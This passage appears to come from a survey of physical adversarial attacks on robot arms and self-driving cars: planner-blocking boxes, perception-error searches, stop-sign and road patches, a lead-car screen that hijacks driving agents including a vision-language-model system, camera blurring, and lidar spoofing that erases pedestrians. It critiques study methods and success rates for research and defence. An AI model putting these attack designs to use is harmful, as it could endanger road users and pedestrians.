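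$$\kappa = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

For example, the function $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + 100v^2)$ has a condition number of 100. Plain gradient descent has to take small steps to avoid overshooting in the steep direction, $v$. With a step size of 1/100, the error in $u$ shrinks by only 1% per step, so it takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. If both curvatures were 1, a single step could reach the minimum. These planners use more sophisticated solvers, but a moving robot can't wait long for a new path.

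The attacker couldn't compute the condition number without knowing the victim's cost function, so it watched how the victim turned to avoid obstacles and positioned itself accordingly. The table shows the outcomes of 100 trials per setting on a map crowded with obstacles. The cautious settings put more weight on avoiding collisions.

| Planner | Setting | Reached goal, no attacker | Reached goal, under attack | Hit the map, under attack |
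|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loco | Default | 98% | 10% | 90% |
| Loco | Cautious | 99% | 53% | 45% |
| Fast, first solver | Default | 84% | 11% | 86% |
| Fast, first solver | Cautious | 100% | 52% | 46% |
| Fast, second solver | Default | 88% | 16% | 82% |
| Fast, second solver | Cautious | 100% | 44% | 48% |

When the other robot moved in a random straight line, the victim reached its goal 90% of the time, so the attacker's positioning made a large difference. Collisions with the map were rare on a second map, which had few obstacles.

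The collision rates depend partly on the simulation's assumption that the victim moves at a constant speed, so it can't slow down or stop when the planner returns a bad path. An emergency brake would probably have turned many of these collisions into needless stops.

The condition number may not be the main cause either. It sometimes jumped during attacks on the Loco planner, but a pursuing robot can also crowd its victim into a wall. A comparison with a robot that simply chased the victim would have helped separate these explanations.

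### Blocking a robot arm with small boxes

In *Occluding the Solution Space*, Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried to block every path a robot arm could take to its goal. The attacker could add one, three or five boxes with 5-centimetre sides. No box could be within 10 centimetres of the arm's starting position or its goal, which ruled out the trivial attack of covering the goal. The arm could finish anywhere in a goal region, so blocking one path wasn't enough.

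The method samples thousands of arm positions and maps the space that the arm occupies most often. It then places each box where it covers the most heavily used space that earlier boxes have left open. The attacker must know the arm's shape and the scene's layout, but never queries the planner. The table gives the range of planning success rates across three simulated scenes and three sampling-based planners, with 500 runs per combination.

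| How the boxes were placed | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 75–98% | 75–99% | 73–99% |
| By querying a planner | 66–99% | 53–86% | 40–75% |
| By covering the most-used space | 62–83% | 22–65% | 0% |

Random placement needed an average of 39 to 93 boxes to stop the planners completely, so the number of obstacles is a poor measure of how much an attacker can do. Tang and colleagues describe the result with five boxes as complete occlusion, but each planner had only five seconds per attempt. The planners found no path in that time, though one may have existed.

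The method in the second row of the table comes from *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners* (Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024). Szvoren and colleagues report that the original experiments raised planning failures to as much as 95%, compared with 25% to 60% for five boxes in the retest. One likely reason is that the original attack aimed to stop the arm from reaching an exact pose, which is easier than keeping it out of a whole region. Wu and colleagues also tested placing obstacles in the robot's blind spots, which Szvoren and colleagues report raised collision rates to as much as 90%. That attack depends on the robot failing to see the obstacle, so the planner isn't the only cause of the collisions.

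Tang and colleagues repeated their attack on a real arm. With three or five boxes, the planner consistently failed and the arm aborted safely, but they do not report how many trials they ran. The boxes had to be rigidly mounted, and the listed constraints do not require a box to rest on a surface. Someone working near the arm would probably notice the boxes.

### Which failures are common, and which are dangerous?

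When the planner has correct information, an attack usually causes needless stops or failures to find a path. A planner that checks its path against every known obstacle should reject an unsafe one, which is usually harmless for a robot arm at rest. A car at speed can't just wait for a path, so it needs a fallback, often braking.

A needless stop usually causes a delay, but it can be dangerous in fast traffic. In *Demo*, Wan, Shen and colleagues' short companion to the PlanFuzz paper, two off-road objects make a simulated Autoware car stop sharply on a motorway exit, and another vehicle hits it from behind. The danger of such a stop depends on the following driver as well as the planner.

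Direct collisions were common only when the victim couldn't slow down or had no information about the obstacle. These studies don't show how often each outcome would occur on the road, because each one searched for a particular kind of failure. PlanFuzz, for example, looked only for excessive caution.

### Perception errors that a detector might plausibly make

A planner can also fail because its information is wrong. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023) changes the list of vehicles that a planner receives. The attack can shift a vehicle's position, rotate it or briefly remove it, but the errors must look like those of a working detector.

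They measured plausibility in two ways. One was a standard detection score that combines missed vehicles with errors in position and orientation. The other was a perception error model, a small neural network trained on the mistakes of BEVFusion, a detector that uses cameras and lidar. For a given scene, the network estimates how likely BEVFusion is to detect each vehicle and how far off the reported position will be, so it can assign a likelihood to any sequence of errors.

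The search began by hiding one vehicle completely. If that caused a collision, the search found the shortest period of hiding that still caused one. It then restored detections at random, with small position errors, and kept changes that improved the detection score without preventing the collision. Each test replayed the same drive in a simulator, with the other vehicles on fixed paths.

Sadeghi and colleagues attacked two planners in five driving situations. They had tuned the system so that 100 random samples from the error model caused no collisions in any situation, but the search still found errors that did. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection out of 384 and position errors averaging 12 centimetres were enough to cause a collision. Most attacks had better detection scores than 99% of BEVFusion's results on real recordings. Their likelihoods under the error model were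 also higher than those of 95% to 99% of the detector's ordinary output.

A high likelihood for one exact sequence doesn't mean that kind of failure is common, because the probability of failure depends on the combined likelihood of all the sequences that cause one. Sadeghi and colleagues say they can't calculate this total.

Sequences with unnaturally small errors also get higher percentiles. Suppose a sequence has 400 detections, each with normally distributed errors in two directions. Zero error is the most likely single value, so a sequence with no errors has a log likelihood about 400 higher than a typical one. A missed vehicle might lower the total by only a few points. Results from the lane-following test fit this explanation. The first stage of the search produced a sequence with 172 of 465 detections missed and no position errors in the rest, and its likelihood was higher than that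 of the later attack, which had far fewer misses.

False data can cause trouble even when it stays within normal sensor noise. In *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, a single false input of this kind pushed groups of robots off course and sometimes caused collisions. As with the altered vehicle lists, the attacker wrote the errors into the data, whereas a physical attacker would have to produce them through the sensors.

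### What isolation means for an imprecise attacker

Sadeghi and colleagues next tested how exact the perception errors had to be to cause a failure. They took the successful attacks, switched some objects between detected and missed, and added random position noise. As these changes grew, the share of attacks that still caused a failure fell quickly, while the detection scores fell more slowly. They conclude that the attacks are relatively isolated, meaning many nearby error sequences with similar scores are harmless.

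Isolation is a serious problem for an attacker who can't control errors exactly. If an attack needs the right error in each of ten frames, and the attacker has an independent 80% chance of producing it in each frame, the whole sequence works only about 11% of the time. A patch or a roadside object gives the attacker much less control than editing the vehicle list directly. The attack using cardboard boards beside the parked Tesla was similarly sensitive to small placement errors.

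The tracker also makes it harder to hide a car. In this system, it registers a vehicle after one detection and keeps it for a second, so an attacker has to suppress every detection for longer than that.

But the search produced some of this isolation. It kept improving the detection score as long as the planner still failed, which tends to leave the final attack at the edge of the region where failures occur. Small random changes can then easily stop the attack from causing a failure. An attacker who doesn't need the errors to look plausible can aim for the middle of that region. Hiding a vehicle for the whole approach, as in the first step of the search, leaves a much wider margin, though a physical attacker would still have to make the detector miss the vehicle throughout.

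## Whole driving systems in simulation

To make a car run a stop sign, an attacker has to keep its software from detecting the sign for most of the approach, even as the view changes from frame to frame and the software retains what it detected a moment ago. Closed-loop simulation can test this because the simulated car's driving decisions change what its cameras capture next.

Several parts of a complete driving system can compensate for a model's mistake. A tracker can keep its record of an object through a few missed detections, and a controller often smooths out sudden changes. Other sensors, such as lidar or GPS, may give readings that conflict with the camera's.

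The car's inertia also limits the effect of a brief error. At 10 m/s, a wrong steering command that bends the path to a 50-metre radius produces a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s². The car moves sideways by 2.5 millimetres during an error that lasts one frame of a camera running at 20 frames a second, and by one metre during an error that lasts a second.

But closed-loop driving can also make an error worse. Once a car has drifted towards the kerb, its cameras show a view that may be rare in its model's training data, so its next decision may be worse than the last.

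### From one frame to a whole approach

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a sign in 90% of frames, and the attacker needs 20 misses in a row, which is one second of driving at 20 frames a second. If each frame is independent of the others, the chance of success is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 12\%.$$

If the frames fail together, the chance can be as high as 90%. This would happen if success depended on something that stays the same throughout the approach, such as the weather or print quality. Most real cases should fall in between, so a per-frame success rate alone isn't enough to work out how often the attack would succeed on a moving car.

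The answer also depends on the tracker's rules. Wang and colleagues tested trackers that start a record only after 3 or 4 detections in a row and delete it after 5, 6 or 40 misses in a row. The next table shows the same 90% attack under some of these rules.

| What the attack must achieve | Independent frames | Frames that fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 20 misses in a row | 12% | 90% |
| No run of 4 detections in 20 frames, so no record starts | 99.8% | 90% |
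| A run of 6 misses within 20 frames, so the record disappears | 97% | 90% |
| 40 misses in a row, so a longer record disappears | 1.5% | 90% |

The attacker's best chance is therefore to hide the sign before the tracker first records it, which is easier when the tracker is slow to start a record. Once the sign is recorded, a tracker that is slow to delete records makes the attack harder.

### Stop signs and braking distance

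In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the earlier stop-sign attacks caused no violations because the tracker had recorded the sign before the car had to brake.

The last point at which the car can begin to brake depends on its speed $v$ and deceleration $a$:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At a deceleration of 6 m/s², this distance is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. Hiding the sign at shorter distances doesn't help the attacker because the car can no longer stop in time. The attack therefore matters only between this distance and the distance at which the detector can first find a clean sign.

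Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks to concentrate on this range. They also corrected the mix of sign sizes used in the search, since earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = Lf/D$ pixels wide in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. As a car approaches the sign at constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to $1/s^2$, so the camera records many more images of the sign when it is distant and looks small than when it is close and looks large.

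Either change alone had a limited effect. Across the six reported combinations of detector and speed, the corrected sizes produced violations in 20% of runs, and the restricted range produced them in 28%. With both changes, the car ran the sign in 43 of 60 runs (72%).

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

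The dashes mark speeds that Wang and colleagues left out because the car ran the sign even without the adversarial pattern. Each remaining figure comes from ten runs, and the 10% for YOLO v5 required a further adjustment to the pattern.

Higher speed helped the attacker because a faster car needs more distance to brake. At 35 mph, the attack on YOLO v5 only had to hide the sign until the car was about 20 metres away, and the detector missed the sign in at least 93% of frames beyond that distance. At 25 mph, the attack had to hide the sign until the car was about 10 metres away, but the unadjusted pattern succeeded in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres.

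The zero violations for the original attacks also depend on how hard the car brakes. In a separate test at 35 mph, Wang and colleagues limited braking to a gentler 3.4 m/s². Under the original attack on YOLO v5, the car then committed violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. Some of these violations might have happened without an attack, because a car braking at that rate from 35 mph needs about 36 metres to stop, and YOLO v5 detected the clean sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. They don't report how the car did with a clean sign in this test.

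The zero result doesn't extend to pedestrians either. An earlier attack used a patterned T-shirt to hide its wearer from a detector. In simulation, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. These figures don't include printing errors, because software had placed the patterns on people in recorded video. There is also no collision rate for an ordinary shirt to compare them with.

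All of these simulations treat the frames within each distance band as independent. Wang and colleagues measured how often the detector found the object in each band, then dropped detections at random to match that rate. A real detector is likely to miss or find the same sign in runs of several frames. Runs of misses would help the attacker erase the tracker's existing record of the sign, but runs of detections would help the tracker start one, so it isn't clear which way the simplification biases the results.

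### A patch on the road, and the code around the model

The stop-sign tests used random draws in place of the camera and the detector. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2025) instead put the patch into the simulated world and had complete driving agents respond to it. They used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and took the agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving software. They did not change the agents' code for the main tests.

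The three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, drive from camera images without lidar. TCP and NEAT predict a series of points for the car to follow, and Rails predicts control commands. Wong and colleagues tested them on a straight road and a right turn in a simulated town. All three agents normally drive both without any infraction.

The attacker knew the weights of the model that processes the images, which is white-box access by the usual definition. But the attacker didn't know the surrounding code, which turned out to matter most. The attacker could place a patch in the scene but couldn't change it afterwards, and didn't have to hide it from people. The patches were very large. The paper gives their sizes as "4m²" for stopping and "6m²" for steering, which probably means squares with sides of 4 and 6 metres, since it uses the same notation for a patch with sides of 12 pixels.

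| Agent | Stopping patch | Steering patch | Steering patch, agent's rules disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Car stops | Car keeps to its lane | Car leaves its lane |
| NEAT | Car stops | Car keeps to its route | Car keeps to its route |
| Rails | Car stops | Not reported | Not reported |

The stopping patch made all three agents stop and fail to finish the route. The result was the same in three trials with TCP. The car did not stop for a patch of random noise or for one optimised without adjusting for how the simulator changes colours, so the effect depended on the right pattern and on fairly accurate colours.

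The steering patches were meant to send the car into the oncoming lane on the straight road and to make it miss the right turn. They changed the direction that TCP's and NEAT's models predicted, but the steering commands stayed close to normal. Both agents compare the predicted direction with the direction of the next GPS target on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent steers towards the target instead.

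Wong and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the model's prediction with a constant left turn, and the car still stayed in its lane. At these two locations, an attack that caused an error that large would fail even if the attacker completely controlled the predicted direction. A smaller error within the rule's tolerance might still affect the steering, and an attacker who knew the rule could aim for one. They also examined the routes in the town and found that TCP's GPS rules alone make steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of the town's locations.

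When they disabled TCP's rules, the same patch made the car leave its lane. With NEAT's rules disabled, the patch still failed, and Wong and colleagues suggest that its PID controller was probably responsible. A PID controller calculates each command from the current error $e_t$, the accumulated past error and the latest change in the error:

$$u_t = K_p e_t + K_i \sum_{j \le t} e_j + K_d (e_t - e_{t-1}).$$

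The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ determine how strongly the controller responds to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The car did leave its lane when Wong and colleagues disabled the rules and fed the controller a constant wrong direction. The patch probably failed because it shifted NEAT's prediction too little or too briefly to change the car's path, so a stronger patch might have succeeded.

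The GPS rules protect against wrong steering but not needless stops, because they replace only the direction. A similar rule for stopping would have to override a model that wants to brake, which would be dangerous if the obstacle were real. The rules can also cause errors in normal driving, as GPS-based rules did in earlier work cited by Wong and colleagues.

Wong and colleagues made the attacker's task easier by switching off realistic lighting on the patches, because CARLA's daylight bleached their colours. The patches then glowed with their own colours in sun or shadow, which paint on a real road would not do. The study covered only two locations in one town, so it shows that code outside the model can stop an attack, but not how often it would.

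### A lead car with a changing screen

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater success in steering the same agent. In the paper's JackZebra attack, another car drives about 12 metres ahead of the victim with a large screen on its back. The attacker tries to lead the victim off its route to a chosen place without causing a crash.

The screen removes two of the constraints on a fixed patch. The attacker can change the pattern during the drive, and the pattern's size in the victim's camera stays roughly constant because the lead car keeps its distance. Sun and colleagues prepared five patterns, each meant to produce a different steering angle, from 18 degrees left to 18 degrees right. A rear-facing camera tracks the victim's movement, and software changes the pattern when the victim strays from the attacker's route.

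They optimised each pattern against the worst surroundings they could find. While the pattern changed to reduce the steering error, a second search altered the background and the other inputs, within limits, to increase it:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{\delta_b,\,\delta_s}\ L(\delta, \delta_b, \delta_s).$$

Here $L$ measures how far the victim's predicted path is from the one the attacker wants, $\delta$ is the pattern, $\delta_b$ is the change to the background, and $\delta_s$ is the change to inputs such as GPS. Expectation over transformations, by contrast, optimises for the average case.

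The main test tried to hijack two driving systems in CARLA, TCP and SimLingo, the second of which is built on a vision-language model. It used 13 ordinary routes, each paired with three false ones that pass through one, two or three intersections. The false route turns a different way from the ordinary one at every intersection. A hijack succeeded if the system came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination in time.

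| Intersections | SimLingo | TCP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| 2 | 12 of 13 | 11 of 13 |
| 3 | 10 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| All routes | 34 of 39 | 34 of 39 |

Hijacks succeeded less often when the attacker had to get the victim through more intersections. If the attacker had an independent 92% chance of success at each intersection, about 10 of 13 hijacks would succeed through three, which matches the result. Some failures came from simulator crashes, and others from narrow roads or traffic lights that separated the two cars, so not every failure reflects a defence.

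Because this attack uses feedback, individual failures matter less than in an attack that needs 20 misses in a row. When the screen changed, SimLingo's steering moved in the intended direction only 73% of the time, but the attacker could correct the rest later. Random steering changes would match the intended direction about 50% of the time. Normal lane-keeping could match it more often, because a victim drifting left would tend to steer right by itself just as the screen switched to a rightward pattern.

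The main tests also lack a comparison with a lead car carrying a blank screen. A driving agent trained on ordinary traffic may have learned to follow the car in front at least some of the time, in which case some of the 34 hijacks could have happened without a pattern. Sun and colleagues report that patterns made for one version of TCP led another version, with a different architecture, along the whole false route on all four routes tested. This could mean that the patterns transfer well, but we would also expect this result if the victim were just following the lead car.

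The weather tests are evidence that the pattern does matter. Sun and colleagues tried 14 combinations of weather and light on one route, and the victim followed the entire false route in 11. Two of the failures came in heavy rain, which blurred the whole view. In the third, the victim could see the lead car clearly, but low sun reflected off its back and changed the pattern's colours. If following the lead car were enough, that reflection shouldn't have prevented the hijack. This is only one run, however, and the blank-screen comparison would be much stronger evidence.

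It is also unclear why TCP resisted steering in the Carnegie Mellon tests but not in these. A moving screen directly ahead may affect the model more than a patch on the road, but that wouldn't explain how the attack works despite a rule that ignores the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues used a later version of CARLA and a version of TCP adapted to a different benchmark, and they don't mention the GPS rule. If that version lacked the rule or applied it more loosely, the two results would be compatible. Running JackZebra against the Carnegie Mellon agent with and without its rules would show whether they explain the difference.

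### A second car that chooses its path

*Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, against a vehicle that misleads or obstructs them only by how it moves. The test platform replays real traffic and generates realistic camera images as the simulated cars move, so planners trained on real photographs can drive in it.

Each test has two rounds. In the opening round, the surrounding traffic replays its recorded movements while the planner drives, and the platform records the planner's path. A prediction model then suggests 32 paths for one of the other vehicles. Each path $\tau$ receives a score based on how likely a real driver would be to take it ($p$), how soon it would hit the victim ($c$), and how jerky it is ($J$):

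$$\text{score}(\tau) = p \cdot c^{\,w_c} \cdot e^{-w_j J(\tau)}.$$

The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ set the balance. In the repeat round, the other vehicle follows the highest-scoring path while the planner drives again and can react. In the forecasting studies discussed earlier, by contrast, the attacker's path was judged mainly by its effect on recorded scenes.

Geng and colleagues report sharp falls in both planners' driving scores and route completion. The motion limits therefore still allow harmful behaviour even when the victim can replan. But the score rewards early collisions and doesn't check whether a competent driver could avoid them. The simulation also updated the planner only twice a second, so it had less chance to respond than it would on a real car. Without a comparison driver in the same scenes, we can't separate weaknesses in the planners from crashes that any driver would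 have had.

### Blurred cameras and a working lidar

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested two CARLA agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, that combine cameras with lidar and so might be expected to cope with the loss of their cameras. They disturbed only the camera images. Their main aim was to build a detector for such attacks, but they first measured the damage the attacks caused.

The study simulated three attacks, none of which uses a patch. One imitates sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. Another imitates electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to the picture. The third, a digital attack, adds faint ghost objects. The attacker had no access to the agents' weights or outputs.

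The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. For example, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light by 0.7. The table shows the scores under the blur attack, with the simulation running at 20 frames a second.

| Agent | No attack | Every frame blurred | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
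| Transfuser | 100 | 0.13 | 18 | 36 |
| Interfuser | 74.24 | 1.47 | 26.13 | 70 |

Transfuser had 11 collisions under continuous blur, even though its lidar worked normally. An extra sensor doesn't protect a car if the model still depends heavily on the camera. Interfuser completed only 9% of the route before it got stuck.

The less severe results are hard to interpret because all the scores come from one 1,130-metre route, with no repeated runs reported. A score of 60 can mean one collision, and a score of 70 can mean running one red light. Small changes in an agent's steering also affect how the surrounding traffic moves, so a collision may happen or not by chance. Strong electromagnetic interference cut Transfuser's score to 0.26 when applied to every frame, had no effect when applied to every fourth frame, and cut it to 21.6 when applied to every eleventh.

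Without an attack, Interfuser scored 74.24 because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. With electromagnetic interference, it scored 100 in three of the nine runs. The attack may have made it less hesitant, or the difference may be chance. Either way, comparing single runs can make an attack look harmless or even helpful.

Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which applies hand-written limits to the model's plans. This is plausible, but the two agents also use different models, and Sahu and colleagues did not test the explanation by switching off the controller, the way Wong and colleagues switched off TCP's rules. The controller also didn't prevent the collapse under continuous blur.

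The simulation also leaves out most of the physical difficulty. It blurs the image in software, whereas a real attacker would have to direct sound at the camera of a moving car with enough power, and for long enough, to have the same effect. The results show what would happen if an attacker could produce the blur, but not how likely an attacker is to succeed in producing it.

### Protection from physics and from engineering

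Rain, glare and distance can keep an adversarial pattern from reaching the model intact, and the car's inertia makes errors lasting a few hundredths of a second almost harmless. But most of the protection demonstrated in these simulations comes from engineering, which determines how the car responds to the errors that remain.

| Protection | Source | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, glare and low image resolution | Physics | Clear weather and short distances |
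| The car's inertia | Physics | Errors that last a second or more, and stopping distances at high speed |
| A tracker's memory | Engineering | Objects that the tracker never recorded |
| Smoothing in the controller | Engineering | Steady errors in one direction |
| GPS checks on steering | Engineering | Needless stops and small deviations |
| A working lidar | Engineering | Models that still rely on the camera |

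TCP is the clearest case, because the same patch on the same simulated road failed with the GPS rules on and succeeded with them off, without any physical change. A manufacturer could add or remove such a rule in a software update, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

Physical and engineering limits also interact. While a tracker keeps a stop sign in memory for two seconds, a car at 25 mph travels about 22 metres, more than twice the distance it needs to stop with firm braking. At 60 mph, the car travels about 54 metres in two seconds but needs about 60 to stop with the same braking, so the same tracker's memory no longer covers the whole stopping distance.

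## Experiments with printed objects, real sensors and test vehicles

A physical attack on a car depends on four things: the object or signal the attacker supplies, the sensor that records it, the software that interprets the recording, and the vehicle that acts on the result. Experiments with real equipment usually test some of these and simulate the rest. Of the experiments below, only an attack on a car's lidar clearly tested all four together, and the car in those trials never exceeded 15 km/h.

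### A dirty patch on the road

Automated lane centring steers a car along the middle of its lane while a human driver supervises. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, attacked the lane-centring software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that runs on more than 80 car models. They designed a large road patch covered in grey marks that resemble dirt. The real lane lines stay visible on the patch, but the marks make the software detect a lane that bends to one side, and the car follows it.

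As in the closed-loop simulations, a single misread frame has almost no effect, because the car limits how fast its steering can turn. At 45 mph, one such frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. Each small swerve also changes what the camera sees next. Sato, Shen and colleagues accounted for this in their search by simulating the car's motion and redrawing recorded road images from its new position.

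They ran four kinds of test, each with different links real.

| Test | Real links | Simulated or missing | Speed and trials | Success criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Road images, driving software | Patch, car's motion | Speed limit of each road; 80 scenarios | Car leaves its lane within 2.5 seconds | 97.5% to 100% |
| Miniature road | Printed patch at 1:12 scale, camera, driving software | Car | Stationary camera; 12 light levels, 45 viewing positions | Steering command matches the designed one | 24.5° left, against 23.4° designed |
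| Driving simulator | Driving software | Patch, camera, car | Start 50 or 100 metres before the patch; 360 runs | Car hits a barrier or a truck | 100% |
| Toyota Camry | Car, steering control, emergency braking | Patch, lane-detection output | 45 km/h; 10 trials with the attack, 10 without | Car hits cardboard boxes beside its lane | 10 of 10 with, 0 of 10 without |

In the recorded drives, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average. The paper compares this with an average driver reaction time of 2.5 seconds and concludes that even an attentive driver could not prevent the car from leaving its lane. This conclusion assumes the driver reacts only once the car begins to drift. In a user study with 100 participants, just under a quarter said they would take over before the most visible version of the patch had any effect. For the two fainter versions, the share was below 15%.

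In these 80 scenarios, an attack succeeds if the car crosses a lane line, whether or not it crashes. On a local road, that takes a drift of only 0.285 metres.

The high success rates depend on very large patches. The main tests used patches 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, the longest of which covered about 190 square metres of road. The next table shows how success fell as the patches got shorter, and compares the attack with two simpler ones.

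| Patch length | Search that simulates the car's motion | Expectation over transformations on one frame | False lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

All three attacks were limited to the same area. A researcher who tried only the second one at 12 metres would have concluded that the car's motion defeats the attack completely. A weak search can make physical constraints look more protective than they are, as with the altered vehicle paths in AdvDO.

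The miniature test is the only one with a printed patch. The pattern still worked after being printed on a laser printer and filmed by OpenPilot's own camera, and the steering command stayed between 20 and 24 degrees to the left in light ranging from sunrise to an overcast midday. The test didn't include direct sun, rain or tyre marks. The camera also stood still, so the test left out the sequence of swerves and changing views that made the attack hard to design. The printed patch represented a 12-metre patch, the length that worked in only two thirds of the recorded drives.

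In the Camry test, Sato, Shen and colleagues fed the lane-detection output from a simulated attack into the real car's software instead of placing a patch on the road. The trials therefore show what the car does if its lane detection fails in that way. The car's forward-collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its emergency braking never activated. The researchers suggest that emergency braking systems brake only when a crash is extremely likely. Cardboard boxes may also be harder to recognise than a truck, so the system might do better against a real vehicle.

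The researchers did not run a full test with a patch on the road. OpenPilot would not engage on the Camry below 45 km/h, which made the test unsafe, and they had no private site where they could lay a patch. They also tested only one production system, using software from 2019, and could not say whether a Tesla or a GM car would be vulnerable. When they moved patches between three versions of OpenPilot's lane-detection model, the attack worked 63% of the time on average.

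Installation also limits the attack, because someone has to place the patch in a live traffic lane after recording the same stretch of road with the same driving system. A version made of eight smaller pieces still succeeded in 93.8% of scenarios, but this was another digital test. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker would want something easier to install.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving lidar

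Spoofing a lidar with false laser pulses can erase real objects from its readings or add objects that aren't there. Earlier physical tests had not exceeded speeds of 5 km/h or distances of 15 metres, so it was unclear whether an attacker could keep a beam on a car at road speed.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two of the road-patch researchers, tested LiDAR spoofing on a private road. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, they placed an automatically aimed device at the roadside and attacked a car from up to 110 metres away.

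| Test | Who drove | Speed | Trials | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a pedestrian | A person | 10 to 60 km/h | 4 runs at each speed | Detector misses the pedestrian |
| Add a false wall | A person | 60 km/h | 4 runs at each speed | Number of false points recorded |
| Erase an inflatable car | Autoware | Up to 5 km/h | Not reported | Car hits it |
| Add a false wall | Autoware | Up to 15 km/h | Not reported | Car stops |

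The attack signal, the lidar and the moving car were real in every test. In the first two tests, nothing on board acted on the lidar's readings, so the attack did not affect braking.

The main result is that the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time at 60 km/h, at distances down to 20 metres from the pedestrian. The paper gives 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. The next table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian with and without the attack, for two lidars. One of them, the AT128, has pulse fingerprinting, a timing check that helps it reject pulses from other sources.

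| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | Livox Horizon, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack at 60 km/h | Hesai AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

The Horizon result is convincing because its detector almost always found the pedestrian when there was no attack, but the sample is small. At 60 km/h a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a lidar that scans ten times a second would make only about 24 scans per 10-metre distance band over four runs.

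For the AT128, the attack made no measurable difference at 20 to 30 metres, where the car would have to start braking. Without an attack, the detector seems to find the pedestrian more reliably from farther away, which is odd. The paper labels these no-attack figures as detection rates, but they may be miss rates. If so, the detector never found the pedestrian beyond 50 metres even without an attack, and the 100% success rates there don't show that the attack worked. The conclusion for 20 to 30 metres holds either way, because the miss rate is about 50% under both readings.

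### How much aiming and timing limited the attack

The attack on the Horizon worked at least as well at 60 km/h as at 10 km/h, even though aiming seems like a severe constraint. An error of one degree misses by about 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres.

The test layout helps explain this. The device stood beside a straight road and faced the oncoming car, so the direction from the device to the car changed slowly. If the device was about 3.5 metres to the side of the car's path and the car was travelling at 60 km/h, that direction would change by about 0.3 degrees a second when the car was 100 metres away, and by less than 4 degrees a second at 30 metres. A car crossing the device's view or coming round a bend would be harder to follow. The device adjusted its aim only horizontally, so the test also needed a flat road and a lidar at a known height.

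The attack still depended on accurate aiming. It erased 97% of the pedestrian's points at 20 to 30 metres, but only about 60% with a version of the device that tolerated less aiming error. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues found that an attack has to erase about 95% of the points to defeat the detector completely.

Timing limited the attacks more than aiming did. To add a false object, the attacker must predict where the lidar will scan next. The researchers therefore tested this attack only on an older lidar with a fixed scanning pattern, where it added about 1,000 false points at 20 to 30 metres. Newer lidars randomise their timing, which blocks this method. Erasing an object requires less precise timing, so the Horizon, a newer design, was still vulnerable.

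Pulse fingerprinting made erasure harder. In a laboratory, the standard attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two lidars with this feature. A revised attack removed nearly all of them, but it has to detect roughly where the lidar is scanning. On the road it often failed to do so, and the paper mainly attributes the weak AT128 results near the braking distance to this failure. The revised attack also covers only a limited part of the view. On one lidar, it removed 96% of points across 20 degrees but only 38% across 60 degrees.

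In the tests with Autoware, the car normally stopped 7 metres before the inflatable vehicle, but under attack it drove into the vehicle. Low speed makes a moving target easier to follow, but it also makes the attack harder, because a car braking at 6 m/s² from 5 km/h stops in less than 20 centimetres. The attack therefore had to hide the obstacle almost until contact. In the other test, the car stopped for a wall that wasn't there and stayed stopped while the attack continued.

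### Would a camera have saved the car?

The Autoware tests relied on lidar to detect obstacles. Many driving systems combine several sensors, and an attacker who erases an object from the lidar's readings leaves it visible to the camera.

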